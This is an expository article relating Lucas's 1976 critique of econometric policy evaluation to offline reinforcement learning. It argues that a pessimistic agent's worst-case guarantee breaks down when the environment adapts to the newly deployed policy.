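# The Lucas critique and pessimistic agents trained on data from an earlier policy

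## Estimated economic models and agents trained on recorded data

The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is the argument that a statistical relation estimated under one government policy is a poor guide to the effects of a different policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. A similar difficulty arises in machine learning when a program learns a new way of acting from a record of how someone acted before. Some of these programs, called pessimistic agents, guard against error by preparing for the worst environment consistent with the record, but that record was made under a different policy.

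In both fields, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A tax cut in one year is an action, while "cut taxes whenever unemployment passes 6 per cent" is a policy, as is a hospital's rule about which patients get which drug. A regime is a period in which one policy is in force and the people it affects have adjusted to it. The first months after a central bank announces a new rule for setting interest rates therefore belong to no regime, because firms and unions are still learning how the bank will behave.

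### Macroeconometric models and the Phillips curve

A macroeconometric model is a system of equations for a national economy, with coefficients that economists estimate from past data. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built the first comprehensive one, for the Netherlands, and by the 1960s such models had grown large. One American model, which forecasters used until spring 1968, had 47 estimated equations and 29 identities (equations that hold by definition, such as total spending equalling the sum of its parts). Its builders fitted it to 68 quarters of data, from 1948 to 1964. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began developing a model with academics in 1966, and its staff used it from 1970, according to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*. The historians Backhouse and Cherrier write in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* that economists of the time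 saw such models as "big science", with problems of organisation as well as of theory and data.

A typical equation in a model of this kind might describe household spending:

C(t) = a + b·Y(t) + c·Y(t−1) + e(t)

Here C(t) is household spending in quarter t, Y(t) is household income in that quarter, Y(t−1) is income in the quarter before, and e(t) is the part of spending the equation leaves unexplained. The economist chooses a, b and c to make the unexplained part as small as possible over the whole sample. Theory had some influence on the choice of variables. For instance, past income belongs in the equation if households judge their future income by what they have earned so far. But modellers mostly kept the terms that fitted the data.

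To compare two policies, the modeller runs the model once for each, entering a different future path for tax rates or government spending. In each run, the modeller solves all the equations one quarter at a time, using each quarter's results to solve the next. The difference between the two runs is the predicted effect of the change in policy, and the values of a, b and c are the same in both.

The Phillips curve became the most famous relation in these models. *The Evolution of Macro Models at the Federal Reserve Board* (Brayton, Levin and colleagues, 1997) describes the Fed's first generation of models as based on the Phillips curve and IS/LM, a standard account of how spending, interest rates and the demand for money are jointly determined. The curve is named after A. W. Phillips, whose 1958 study of nearly a century of British data found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low.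 The relation that fitted the years 1861–1913 also fitted 1913–48 and 1948–57 about as well, and Phillips concluded that wages would stop rising at about 5 per cent unemployment.

Two years later Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, looked for the same relation in American data and turned it into a relation between unemployment and prices. If output per worker and wages both grow by 2½ per cent a year, the labour cost of each unit of output does not change, so prices can stay roughly constant. They guessed that keeping American prices stable would require about 5½ per cent unemployment, and that reducing unemployment to 3 per cent would mean inflation of about 4½ per cent a year. In the caption to their diagram they called the curve a "menu of choice", and many later writers have understood it that way. On this reading, a government chooses how much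 inflation to tolerate and gets the unemployment rate that goes with it.

The American data were much less tidy than the British, and Samuelson and Solow admitted that the points looked scattered at first sight. They set aside 1933 to 1941 as a special case. They also thought that the curve had already moved once. Early in the century and in the 1920s, 4 or 5 per cent unemployment had been enough to stop manufacturing wages from rising, but after the Second World War it seemed to take about 8 per cent. They warned that policy itself might move the curve again. A few years of weak demand could lower people's expectations about wages, so that keeping prices stable would later require less unemployment. Those years could instead leave some workers unemployable, so that keeping prices stable would require more. Samuelson and Solow had no evidence to decide between these possibilities and did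 not try to.

Historians therefore disagree about how far anyone in the 1960s took the menu literally. Forder argues in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* that the 1960 paper did not present a stable relation for governments to exploit, and that readers in that decade did not take it as a case for inflation. The paper's own warning supports his first claim. The underlying dispute is much older than Phillips. In *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, Humphrey (1986) points to John Stuart Mill in 1833 as a sign that economists have long disagreed about whether the trade-off is permanent, lasts only until expectations catch up with inflation, or offers nothing that a government can use. The menu reading assumes that a curve estimated under past policies will stay in place when a government adopts a new policy to move along it.

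### Markov decision processes and offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, the agent, can learn to act so as to collect reward. It usually describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define by five components in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. For example, when a doctor treats a long illness, the state s is the patient's condition at a visit, and the action a is the drug the doctor prescribes. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are the chances of each possible condition s′ at the next visit, given the present condition and the drug. The reward r(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the immediate result is. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each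 step the agent has to wait for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ], starting from state s

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now, and no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the agent knows P and r, finding the policy with the highest value is a routine computation. Usually the agent does not know P and has to learn about it from data.

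An agent can get its data by experimenting, as programs do when they learn to play games against a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this is often not an option when the environment includes people, as in clinical trials, online teaching and recommendation systems. Nobody has an accurate simulator of the patients, students or users, and an agent that experiments on real people can harm them, especially early on, when it knows least. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed record of past decisions, with no further contact with the environment. Each line of the record holds a state, the action that followed, the reward and the next state.

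The behaviour policy, often written μ, is the policy that produced the actions in the record. In the example, it is the habits of the hospital's doctors. The deployed policy, π, is the one that the agent computes from the record and then follows. The agent cannot change μ after the fact, and in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) do not assume that the agent knows μ.

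How much the agent can learn about π therefore depends on coverage, which is how often the data contain the situations and actions that π would lead to. If the doctors never gave a certain drug to elderly patients, the record contains no evidence about a policy that would. Chen and colleagues measure coverage by a ratio. For each pair of a state and an action, they divide the share of time that the best policy would spend on that pair by the pair's share of the record, and they take the largest result. This ratio is 1 if the record matches what the best policy would do, and infinite if that policy would ever reach a pair that is missing from the record.

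Researchers differ in how much coverage they assume. Yin and colleagues set out a range, from a record that includes every action in every state the agent could reach to one that includes only what a single optimal policy would do. Real records tend to be narrow, because doctors and companies do not normally act at random. Steier (2025) stresses in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that the agent inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy, cannot improve it, and has to protect itself against the gaps. Pessimism is the usual means of protection.

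### Uncertainty sets and worst-case choice

Suppose that an agent must choose between two actions, A and B, and that each either succeeds or fails. In the record A succeeded in 60 per cent of 10,000 trials and B in 70 per cent of 10. An agent that goes by the averages takes B. Yet seven successes in ten is weak evidence. For a success rate p in n trials, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

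p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

which comes to 0.59–0.61 for A and 0.42–0.98 for B. The pessimistic agent compares the lower limits, 0.59 and 0.42, and takes A. (The approximation is crude for ten trials. An exact calculation puts B's lower limit nearer 0.35, and the choice is the same.)

The pessimist may well be passing up the better action. B's true success rate could be 0.9, and if B had maintained its 70 per cent success rate over 70 trials, its lower limit would have exceeded A's. An agent that could experiment would run those trials. An offline agent has only the record, in which the behaviour policy chose A about a thousand times as often as B. The coverage ratio is 1.001 for a policy of always choosing A and 1,001 for a policy of always choosing B.

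When an agent compares many actions, the one with the highest average reward in the record has often been lucky, so its average overstates how good it is. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this the optimizer's curse, and it holds even if each estimate is right on average. A longer record does not always help. Chen and colleagues give an example with a good action, whose average reward is 1, and a bad action, whose average reward is 0, with random noise in every observation. The record contains the bad action just once. At least 15 per cent of the time, that single observation is 1 or more, and half the time the average for the good action falls slightly below 1. An agent that follows the averages will therefore choose the bad action at least 7.5 per cent of the time, however many more observations of the good one it has. Subtracting a penalty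 that shrinks as the number of trials grows removes the problem, because an action tried only once gets a very large penalty. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proposed this rule for choosing among actions from a fixed record.

The general form of the idea replaces the two intervals with an uncertainty set, U: the set of environments that the agent treats as possible after seeing the data. In the small case, U contains every pair of success rates in which A's lies between 0.59 and 0.61 and B's between 0.42 and 0.98. For each action the agent finds the member of U in which that action does worst, and then it picks the action whose worst case is best. With states and transitions the rule is the same, except that the agent chooses among whole policies:

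choose the π that maximises min V^π(P), with the minimum over all P in U

where V^π(P) is the value of π in an environment with transition probabilities P. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) states the problem in this form. Its set contains the environments that stay close to the best-fitting one on the states and actions in the record. The distance between two environments is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event.

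The set has to be wide where the record has little or no data on an action in a given state. Some methods have the same effect without defining a set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that a class of these methods is equivalent to assuming that any action outside the record earns the lowest possible reward.

The agent does not have to go through the policies one by one. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure that starts by giving every state a value of zero and then repeatedly updates the estimate for each state and action:

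Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′), with the minimum over all P in U

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Q(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V(s′) is the highest Q available in state s′. At every step, the agent plans as if an opponent picked the least favourable transition probabilities that U allows. After enough rounds the Q values converge, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state. This method is appealing because, as *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) points out, a policy's true value cannot be lower than its worst-case value if U contains the true environment.

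The interval around A's 60 per cent allows for chance variation in 10,000 draws from a fixed success rate. Uncertainty sets of this kind allow for similar error in estimates of a whole environment, which is also treated as fixed. Chen and colleagues take P and r to be constant over time, and P(s′ | s, a) depends on the action but not on the policy that chose it. As Li and colleagues note, the usual methods for estimating a new policy's value from old data also assume that the old and new policies face the same transition probabilities. This assumption is safe enough for dice but less obviously safe for people. Yin and colleagues mention recommendation systems, whose users change their behaviour and preferences in response to what they see. The wage bargainers behind the Phillips curve might likewise change their expectations if the government changed its policy. If the environment changes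 because the policy changed, what does the worst case protect against?

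## Lucas's argument, premise by premise

Lucas's argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) has two premises. The first is that the equations of an econometric model consist of people's optimal decision rules. The second is that those rules change systematically when the series that matter to people, such as prices, incomes and tax rates, start to follow a different pattern. Lucas concludes that any change in policy will systematically change the equations.

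Lucas's paper began as a survey of the evidence on the Phillips curve, which the organiser of a 1973 conference in Rochester had asked him to write (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*). The large forecasting models implied that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanent inflation, and economic theory implied that it could not. Lucas set out to show that the models provided no evidence on the question.

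Lucas assumes that the modeller can perfectly describe the economy as it was before a policy change. The model is wrong after the change because the economy's true structure is different, and more data from the earlier period would not correct this. Statisticians usually worry instead about errors from short samples or equations that leave something out.

### Fixed coefficients and coefficients that depend on policy

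The standard model, in Lucas's notation, is

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, e(t) )

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is the variables that come from outside the model, including tax rates and the money supply, and e(t) is a random shock. θ contains the coefficients, such as the a, b and c of a household spending equation. In this model a policy is a list of future values of x, and the estimated θ is the same for every list.

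Lucas objects that a household could not work out a best decision rule if the future path of x were arbitrary, except in trivial cases where it can safely ignore the future. A household deciding how much to save, for example, needs some view of its future income and taxes. Its actual rule, which the modeller has captured in θ, must therefore already depend on a view about how x behaves. Holding θ fixed when x starts to behave differently means assuming that the household keeps its old view after that view has become false.

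The alternative has two equations:

x(t) = G( y(t), λ, η(t) )

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t) )

The first equation is the policy, now a rule with parameters λ and a random disturbance η. One of the parameters might be how far the central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises by a point. The second equation makes the coefficients of behaviour, θ, a function of λ. A change in λ therefore changes both the path of x, which the old model can handle, and θ, which the old model holds constant. The econometrician now has to estimate the whole function θ(λ), but data from a single regime give its value at only one point, so theory has to supply the rest.

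Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, think that Lucas made an ordinary statistical problem look insoluble. In their version, next period's inflation is Aπ + Bi, where π is current inflation and i is the interest rate, and the central bank sets i = Fπ. Anyone who looks only at inflation sees a fraction A + BF of it carry over from one period to the next. If A is 0.9, B is −0.5 and F is 0.4, that fraction is 0.7, and it drops to 0.4 if the bank raises F to 1. An economist who had estimated A and B separately would have predicted the drop. Estimating them separately is hard when inflation and the interest rate influence each other, but econometricians have methods for it.

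This is a fair account of the first channel, but it leaves out the second. It keeps A and B fixed when the bank changes its rule, whereas in Lucas's equations the response to a given interest rate can change too. Chatelain and Ralf come closer to that when they break A down into A′ + B′F′, where F′ describes how households and firms respond to inflation. They rightly point out that writing down a theory of household choice does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to estimate A′, B′ and F′ separately.

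### Optimising, looking ahead and knowing the rule

Taken literally, the first premise requires every household and firm to follow the best possible rule, which few people would defend as a description. The negative conclusion requires only that habits eventually respond to changed conditions. A shopkeeper might raise prices by 2 per cent every January out of habit, lose money for a few years when inflation reaches 6 per cent, and then switch to 6. An equation fitted to the years of 2 per cent would then fail, even though the shopkeeper never optimised anything. Optimisation adds a prediction of where behaviour will settle. The premise fails completely only if habits never respond to anything, in which case θ is a constant and the old models were right to treat it as one.

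The future also has to matter to the decision. It hardly matters to someone buying bread, but it matters a great deal to a firm ordering machinery or a union signing a three-year contract. The second premise is similarly limited, since it covers only series that are relevant to the person deciding. A policy change that alters none of those series doesn't change that person's decision rule, so the premises don't support a conclusion about "any change in policy". They also don't specify how large the changes are. The syllogism holds whether a coefficient moves by 1 per cent or changes sign, so one can still reply that small policy changes do little harm.

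Whether people know the new rule is a separate matter. In his examples, Lucas relies on rational expectations, the economist John Muth's term for the assumption that the probabilities people assign are the true ones. Lucas denies that this gives people "unnatural powers" of seeing through a government's intentions. He claims that an outside observer can predict people's responses only when both understand the policy in the same way.

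Goutsmedt and colleagues describe rational expectations as one possible solution to the problem Lucas raised, not an implication of his critique, though readers have often treated the two as a single doctrine. The logic supports this distinction. If people learn about the new rule slowly or misunderstand it, θ still changes, but the economist can no longer calculate how. The public's ignorance therefore undermines Lucas's remedy, but his critique still applies unless people never notice the change.

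### Household spending

Lucas takes the first example from Milton Friedman's theory of consumption, in which households spend a fixed share k of their permanent income. Permanent income is the constant yearly amount that would be worth as much to the household as the income it actually expects:

permanent income = (1 − γ) × [ y(t) + γ·E y(t+1) + γ²·E y(t+2) + … ]

Here y(t) is the household's income in year t, E denotes an expected value, and γ is a discount factor, as in reinforcement learning.

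Muth had worked out how a household should form these expectations if its income has two parts, one that wanders slowly and one that is a windfall or a loss for that year only. The best forecast is the same for every future year. It is a weighted average of incomes so far, with weight 1 − h on this year's, (1 − h)h on last year's, (1 − h)h² on the year before, and so on. (Lucas writes λ for h, but λ already stands for policy here.) Substituting that forecast gives the household's spending, apart from a random term:

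c(t) = k(1 − γ)·y(t) + kγ(1 − h) × [ y(t) + h·y(t−1) + h²·y(t−2) + … ]

Large models contained equations like this one. A modeller who found it by trial and error, knowing nothing of Friedman's or Muth's work, would see it predict well as long as incomes kept behaving as before.

Now suppose that the government announces a supplement of X a year, for ever. Permanent income rises by X at once, and spending rises by kX. The conventional method adds X to future incomes and puts them through the equation, which gives an effect in the nth year of

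kX × (1 − γhⁿ)

With γ = 0.95 and h = 0.7, values chosen only for illustration, the forecast is 34 per cent of the true effect in the first year, 84 per cent in the fifth and 97 per cent in the tenth. The forecast is too low because its coefficients reflect the old data, in which a sudden rise in income was usually a windfall, while the household knows that this rise is not a windfall.

The error in that case dies away, so a modeller might hope that long-run forecasts are safe. They are not. If the supplement grows by a factor g each year, with g above 1 but below 1/γ, the ratio of the forecast effect to the true effect settles at

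(1 − gγ) × { 1 + gγ(1 − h) / [ (1 − γ)(g − h) ] }

With growth of 2 per cent a year and the same γ and h, the ratio is 0.59, so the forecast misses about two fifths of the effect, however long the modeller waits. The formula puts the ratio below 1 for every supplement that grows, although Lucas remarks that it can lie on either side of 1. It is below 1 because the household counts future growth in its permanent income, while the equation averages only income already received.

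A third policy makes the supplement random, positive in some years and negative in others, with an average of zero. Average spending does not change, as the old equation correctly predicts. But a single year's income is now a less reliable guide to lasting income, and households that know this give the current year less weight. If the supplements doubled the variance of the one-year part of income, 1 − h would fall from 0.30 to about 0.22. The old equation's predictions of how much spending fluctuates would be wrong and would remain wrong.

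### A tax credit for investment

The second example concerns a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits in 1967, in work Lucas considered the best of its kind. Their method treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often want a credit to fight a recession, and such a credit is meant to be temporary so that firms bring their purchases forward.

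How much this matters depends on the cost of holding a machine for a year. Suppose a new machine costs 100, the firm's cost of capital is 14 per cent a year (r = 0.14), and the machine wears out at 15 per cent a year (δ = 0.15). A firm that buys the machine, uses it for a year and sells what remains needs 114 to repay its investors and gets 85 from the sale, so holding the machine for the year costs it 29.

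If a credit of 10 per cent is in force and everyone expects it to last for ever, the firm pays 90 for the machine and needs to get back 102.6 a year later. The 85 per cent of the machine that remains sells for only 76.5, because any buyer could get the credit on a new one. Using the machine for the year therefore costs the firm 26.1, which is 2.9 less than it would cost without the credit.

If the credit will certainly end after this year, the firm still needs 102.6, but the used machine now sells for the full 85, so the cost of holding it is 17.6. In years without a credit, firms know that one may come and reduce the resale value of whatever they buy today. If the chance of a credit next year is one in five, the expected resale value is 83.3 and the cost of holding the machine is 30.7. When the credit comes on, the cost therefore drops by 13.1, from 30.7 to 17.6. This is about 4.5 times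 the drop of 2.9 that the conventional method assumes.

In general, let q be the chance of a credit next year if there is none now, and p the chance that a credit now in force continues. The ratio of the true effect to the conventional estimate is

[ 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ) ] / (r + δ)

The example above has p = 0 and q = 1/5, so the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one. The ratio is 1.99/0.29, or about 7, at the extreme where q is near 1 and p is near 0. It is 1 when q is near 0 and p is near 1, and the conventional estimate is then correct. In Lucas's model, the amount of capital firms want falls linearly as this cost rises, so the same ratios apply to investment.

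The exact figures assume that firms adjust fully within one year. Lucas expected more realistic delays to reduce the 4.5 somewhat, but still thought the true stimulus might be several times the conventional estimate. The ratios also compare years with and without the credit under a policy whose odds firms already know. They do not measure the effect of introducing the on-and-off credit where none existed before. Introducing it discourages investment in years without the credit, because it raises the cost of holding a machine from 29 to 30.7.

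### The Phillips curve

Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as the classic case of economists mistaking a fitted relation for a trade-off that a government could use. Lucas's version of the curve has many separate markets, all selling the same good. A seller sees the price in one market but not the general price level. When the local price rises, demand there may have risen relative to other markets, which would make it profitable to produce more, or all prices may have risen together, which would not.

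Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected, and τ² the variance of local prices around the general level. (Prices and output are in logarithms.) The seller's best guess attributes a fraction θ of any surprise in the local price to local conditions, where

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

This θ is a single number between 0 and 1. If sellers respond to a believed change in their relative price with strength β, total output is

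output = trend + θβ × (price level − expected price level)

Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years and that θβ is 0.5. When inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above trend. An economist who plots the data finds a stable relation with a slope of 0.5. The government then adopts 4 per cent as its normal rate. Sellers come to expect 4 per cent, so it no longer surprises them, and output returns to trend. The relation between output and inflation has shifted by 2 percentage points, even though output responds to surprises as it did before.

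The slope can change too. If τ² is 1 and a more erratic policy raises σ² from 1 to 3, θ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Each surprise then has half its former effect on output, because sellers have learned that a higher price usually means higher prices everywhere. Both σ² and the average inflation rate are parameters of policy, so here theory gives the function θ(λ) explicitly.

Economists had tried to test whether permanent inflation affects output by adding up the coefficients on present and past inflation in their models. Lucas shows that this sum is uninformative. If a fraction ρ of each year's inflation normally carries over into the next, the fitted equation has coefficients of θβ on this year's inflation and −θβρ on last year's, which add up to θβ(1 − ρ). With θβ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the supposed long-run slope is 0.2, even though higher permanent inflation has no effect on output in the model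 economy.

Lucas's example is limited as evidence about actual inflation. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* objects that it allows only one good and one kind of mistake, misreading the general price level. Output in one market has no effect on demand in another, and a model in which it did might give a different answer about permanent inflation. This objection weakens the case for Lucas's view of the Phillips curve but barely affects the critique. One coherent example of an economy where the curve is stable but useless for policy is enough to show that stability in past data doesn't prove a government can exploit the curve.

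### Why good forecasts are weak evidence about policy

The forecasting models had a good record, and Lucas praised it. Under the standard theory, which treats θ as fixed, a model that forecasts accurately a few quarters ahead should also reliably predict the long-run effects of policy.

But the forecasters did not work as if θ were fixed. They seldom used the available data for 1929 to 1946, although with a fixed θ every extra observation helps and unusual years help most. They re-estimated their equations often. After a run of errors in one direction they shifted an equation's intercept to cancel them, which made their forecasts better than those of the published model. Lucas compares this practice with a method that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed, in which the coefficients drift at random:

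θ(t+1) = θ(t) + a random step

If the typical step is 0.01 a quarter, a coefficient is uncertain by about 0.01 one quarter ahead and by 0.1 after 25 years, and the uncertainty keeps growing without limit. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating the coefficients stays close to their current values, but using today's coefficients to compare two policies over several decades is of very little use. Lucas attributes the drift partly to people adapting to policy changes and partly to other causes, such as technical progress.

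Another reason is simpler and does not depend on drift. The household spending equation would pass any forecasting test that used data from before the supplement. Those data all come from one regime, so such a test cannot compare one regime with another.

Lucas thought θ could change too quickly for a government to ignore, even if it cared mostly about the next few quarters. When a government imposes an income tax surcharge and says that it is temporary, permanent income hardly falls, so people keep up their spending while their disposable income drops. The share of disposable income that they spend therefore jumps at once. Slow changes matter as well. Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way in the United States, but not the unfavourable shift of the curve that followed.

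### Announced and unannounced changes

The remedy works only for some policy changes. If a government makes a series of decisions with no stated pattern, people learn what it is doing gradually, and for a time they may see only more noise. Lucas expects θ to change in that case too, but in a way econometricians cannot predict. If the government instead adopts a new rule after open discussion, and people understand it, economists have some hope of working out θ(λ) in advance. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must, in Lucas's words, "take the latter into their confidence".

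For example, to evaluate the 1962 tax credit, an economist would need to know what rule firms believed the government was following. That would be difficult, because the credit was so new that firms may have had no settled belief.

Lucas therefore prefers fixed rules to case-by-case judgement, but on narrow grounds. Officials using their judgement might well do better than any rule, but nobody could establish that from data, because there is no λ to evaluate. This doesn't rule out testing policies that respond to the state of the economy, since such a policy is itself a rule, with the general form x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)). Chatelain and Ralf quote Lucas's sentence on this point as if it did rule out such tests.

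### Autonomy and structural relations

Lucas wrote that most of his argument was implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and, earlier, Frank Knight. In a footnote he added Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak, another founder of econometrics. Goutsmedt and colleagues find that both men had seen the problem but thought it rare. Marschak expected few policy changes to alter the structure of the economy, and Tinbergen associated such alterations with occasional long-term reforms. Lucas thought that policy changes normally altered the structure.

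The Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo, whom the paper does not mention, had named the problem more than thirty years earlier. In a 1938 memorandum on Tinbergen's models, later published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, Frisch distinguished autonomous relations, which continue to hold when other parts of the economy change, from "coflux" relations, which hold only while those parts stay the same. Frisch thought that Tinbergen had found only coflux relations. A contributor to the discussions printed in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique* suggests testing whether a relation would remain the same if it were moved from one system of equations to another.

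In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) explains the idea with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver could measure exactly how top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. That would be enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but the driver would learn nothing from it about how the car works. The measured relation would fail as soon as some part of the engine changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold.

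Haavelmo also saw why economists often end up with fragile relations. Over any one period, the data often look simpler than theory suggests because many things that could vary do not. Modellers then drop the terms that seem unnecessary, which may include the ones that would have explained the next break. For instance, if two outside variables have always risen together, an equation with only one of them will fit well until a government changes one without the other.

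Later economists replaced "autonomous" with "structural". A structural relation is one that stays the same under a stated class of policy changes. A reduced-form relation, as the term is used here, is a statistical relation between observed variables that mixes people's aims with their response to the current policy. The household spending equation is reduced-form because it combines k and γ, which describe the household, with h, which describes how its income has behaved. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, warns that "reduced form" has several conflicting meanings. He credits the clearest statement of the original idea of structure to a 1962 paper by Leonid Hurwicz, whom Lucas does not cite either.

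Hurwicz defines "structural" relative to a class of interventions. Heckman (2023) explains in *Econometric Causality* that a structural relation need not hold under every intervention, and that whether a relation is structural doesn't depend on the form of its equation or how it is estimated. Haavelmo had already treated autonomy as a matter of degree, where a relation is more autonomous the larger the set of possible economies in which it holds. Any system of relations might follow from a deeper one that holds in more of those economies.

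Marschak's best-known example, from 1953, illustrates such a class. A government plans to tax a good for the first time, so it has no past experience of the tax to draw on. Suppose that buyers want 120 − 2P units when they pay a price P, and that sellers offer 3P units when they receive P. Without a tax, the price is 24 and sales are 72. Under a 50 per cent tax, buyers pay 1.5 times what sellers receive, so sellers receive 20, buyers pay 30 and sales fall to 60. The forecast is possible because prices have varied in the past for other reasons, such as harvests, and because buyers presumably react to a higher price in the same way whatever its cause. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, stresses that the second condition is as necessary as the first. If the government taxed the good at random, and buyers had never faced that kind of uncertainty, no estimate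 from the old data would settle how they would respond.

The same demand curve can thus be structural for a permanent tax but not for one that everybody knows will end next month, because many buyers would wait. In Heckman's account, Lucas added expectations and explicit decisions under uncertainty to Marschak's analysis. That moved the search for stable relations from demand curves and spending equations to the tastes and technology underlying them. A modeller cannot prove from the data that even these will survive the changes a government might make, and has to judge which relations will. Haavelmo called that judgement an art, which depends on intuition and knowledge of the facts.

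## Why a pessimistic agent's guarantee can fail in the same way

The equations that Lucas used for an economy also fit the environment of a reinforcement learning agent. In y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)), when the present state y and the government's action x are fixed, the random shock e gives each possible next state a probability, and the coefficients θ determine those probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) gives the same kind of probabilities for an agent that takes action a in state s. Lucas's rule x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)) gives a probability for each action in each state, so it is a policy π, and changing λ changes π.

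| In Lucas's argument | For a pessimistic agent |
|---|---|
| The old regime, which produced the sample | The period in which the behaviour policy μ produced the record |
| The coefficients θ | The transition probabilities P |
| The new rule, with a different λ | The deployed policy π |
| The estimate of θ, with its margin of error | The uncertainty set U |
| The function θ(λ) | The policy-dependent environment P_π |

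P_π is the set of transition probabilities that hold once policy π is in force and the people it affects have adjusted to it. Standard offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent of P_π because it assumes a fixed environment. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most other reinforcement learning research also ignores the deployed policy's effect on the environment.

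In Lucas's model, θ changes because households and firms revise their decision rules. Reinforcement learning does not represent those rules separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that "environment" in this field covers everything outside the agent, including other agents and the way markets clear. P therefore includes both the chemistry of a drug and a patient's willingness to take it. This can make P look like a physical constant even when part of it is people's response to μ.

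Reinforcement learning studies how actions affect later states, but that alone doesn't solve this problem. Lucas was criticising dynamic models too, as Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, and economists in the 1970s knew optimal control well. Hardt and Recht illustrate his objection with the English window tax of 1696. The number of windows in a house had been a good guide to the owner's wealth, but it became a worse one once the tax gave people a reason to brick windows up.

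A Markov decision process can represent the effect of one action on the next state. For example, a shipper may be more careful next week if customs officers open one of its crates today. Comparing opened and unopened crates in the record can reveal this effect. But no comparison within the record can reveal how the shipper responded to the rule "open half of all crates", because that rule was in force throughout.

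### The guarantee

Write P* for the true environment. A pessimistic agent's guarantee then has two steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the uncertainty set U contains P*.
2. If U contains P*, then min V^π(P) ≤ V^π(P*) for every policy π, with the minimum over all P in U.

The first step is statistical. The designer picks a small δ, such as 0.05, and the probability refers to the random sampling of the data in the record. The second step holds because the smallest number in a list cannot exceed any other number in it. Together they mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a version of this guarantee for a set of environments fitted to a dataset.

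The bound has to hold for all policies at once, because the agent chooses its policy after looking at the data. If the bounds for different policies failed on different records, the optimizer's curse would apply to the bounds themselves. A single fixed P* avoids this because, if P* is in U, the bound holds for every policy, including the one the agent chooses.

The agent's performance also depends on how tight the bound is, but this requirement is much weaker. Jiang and Xie show for a related method that the bound must be valid for every policy but needs to be close to the true value for only one. The agent will then do nearly as well as that policy, which can be any policy the data cover.

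### The step that fails

If the environment depends on the policy, the symbol P* refers to both P_μ, the environment that produced the record, and P_π, the environment in which the agent will act. The first step shows that U probably contains P_μ, but the second step requires U to contain P_π. Each step is still correct, but the guarantee no longer follows from them, because the argument tacitly assumed that P_μ and P_π were the same by using one symbol for both.

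The guarantee still gives a lower bound on V^π(P_μ), which is what the new policy would earn if everyone went on behaving as they did under the old one. But the agent will receive V^π(P_π), which is what the new policy earns once people have adjusted to it. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) distinguish the two by labelling each value with both the policy the agent follows and the policy to which the environment has adjusted.

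A longer record from the earlier policy does not help. Hardt and Recht derive an upper bound on the loss from planning with an estimated environment, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. But this bound covers only the error in estimating P_μ. The distance between P_μ and P_π is not a sampling error, so it does not depend on N. As the record grows, U shrinks around P_μ, and if P_π differs from P_μ, U will exclude it once U is small enough. Lucas likewise based his argument on a change in the true structure, not on errors in estimating the old one.

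Choosing a smaller δ does not help much either. It lowers the chance that an unlucky record misleads the agent, but when P_π is far outside U, almost every record misleads it. Going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence widens the usual approximate interval by only about 31 per cent.

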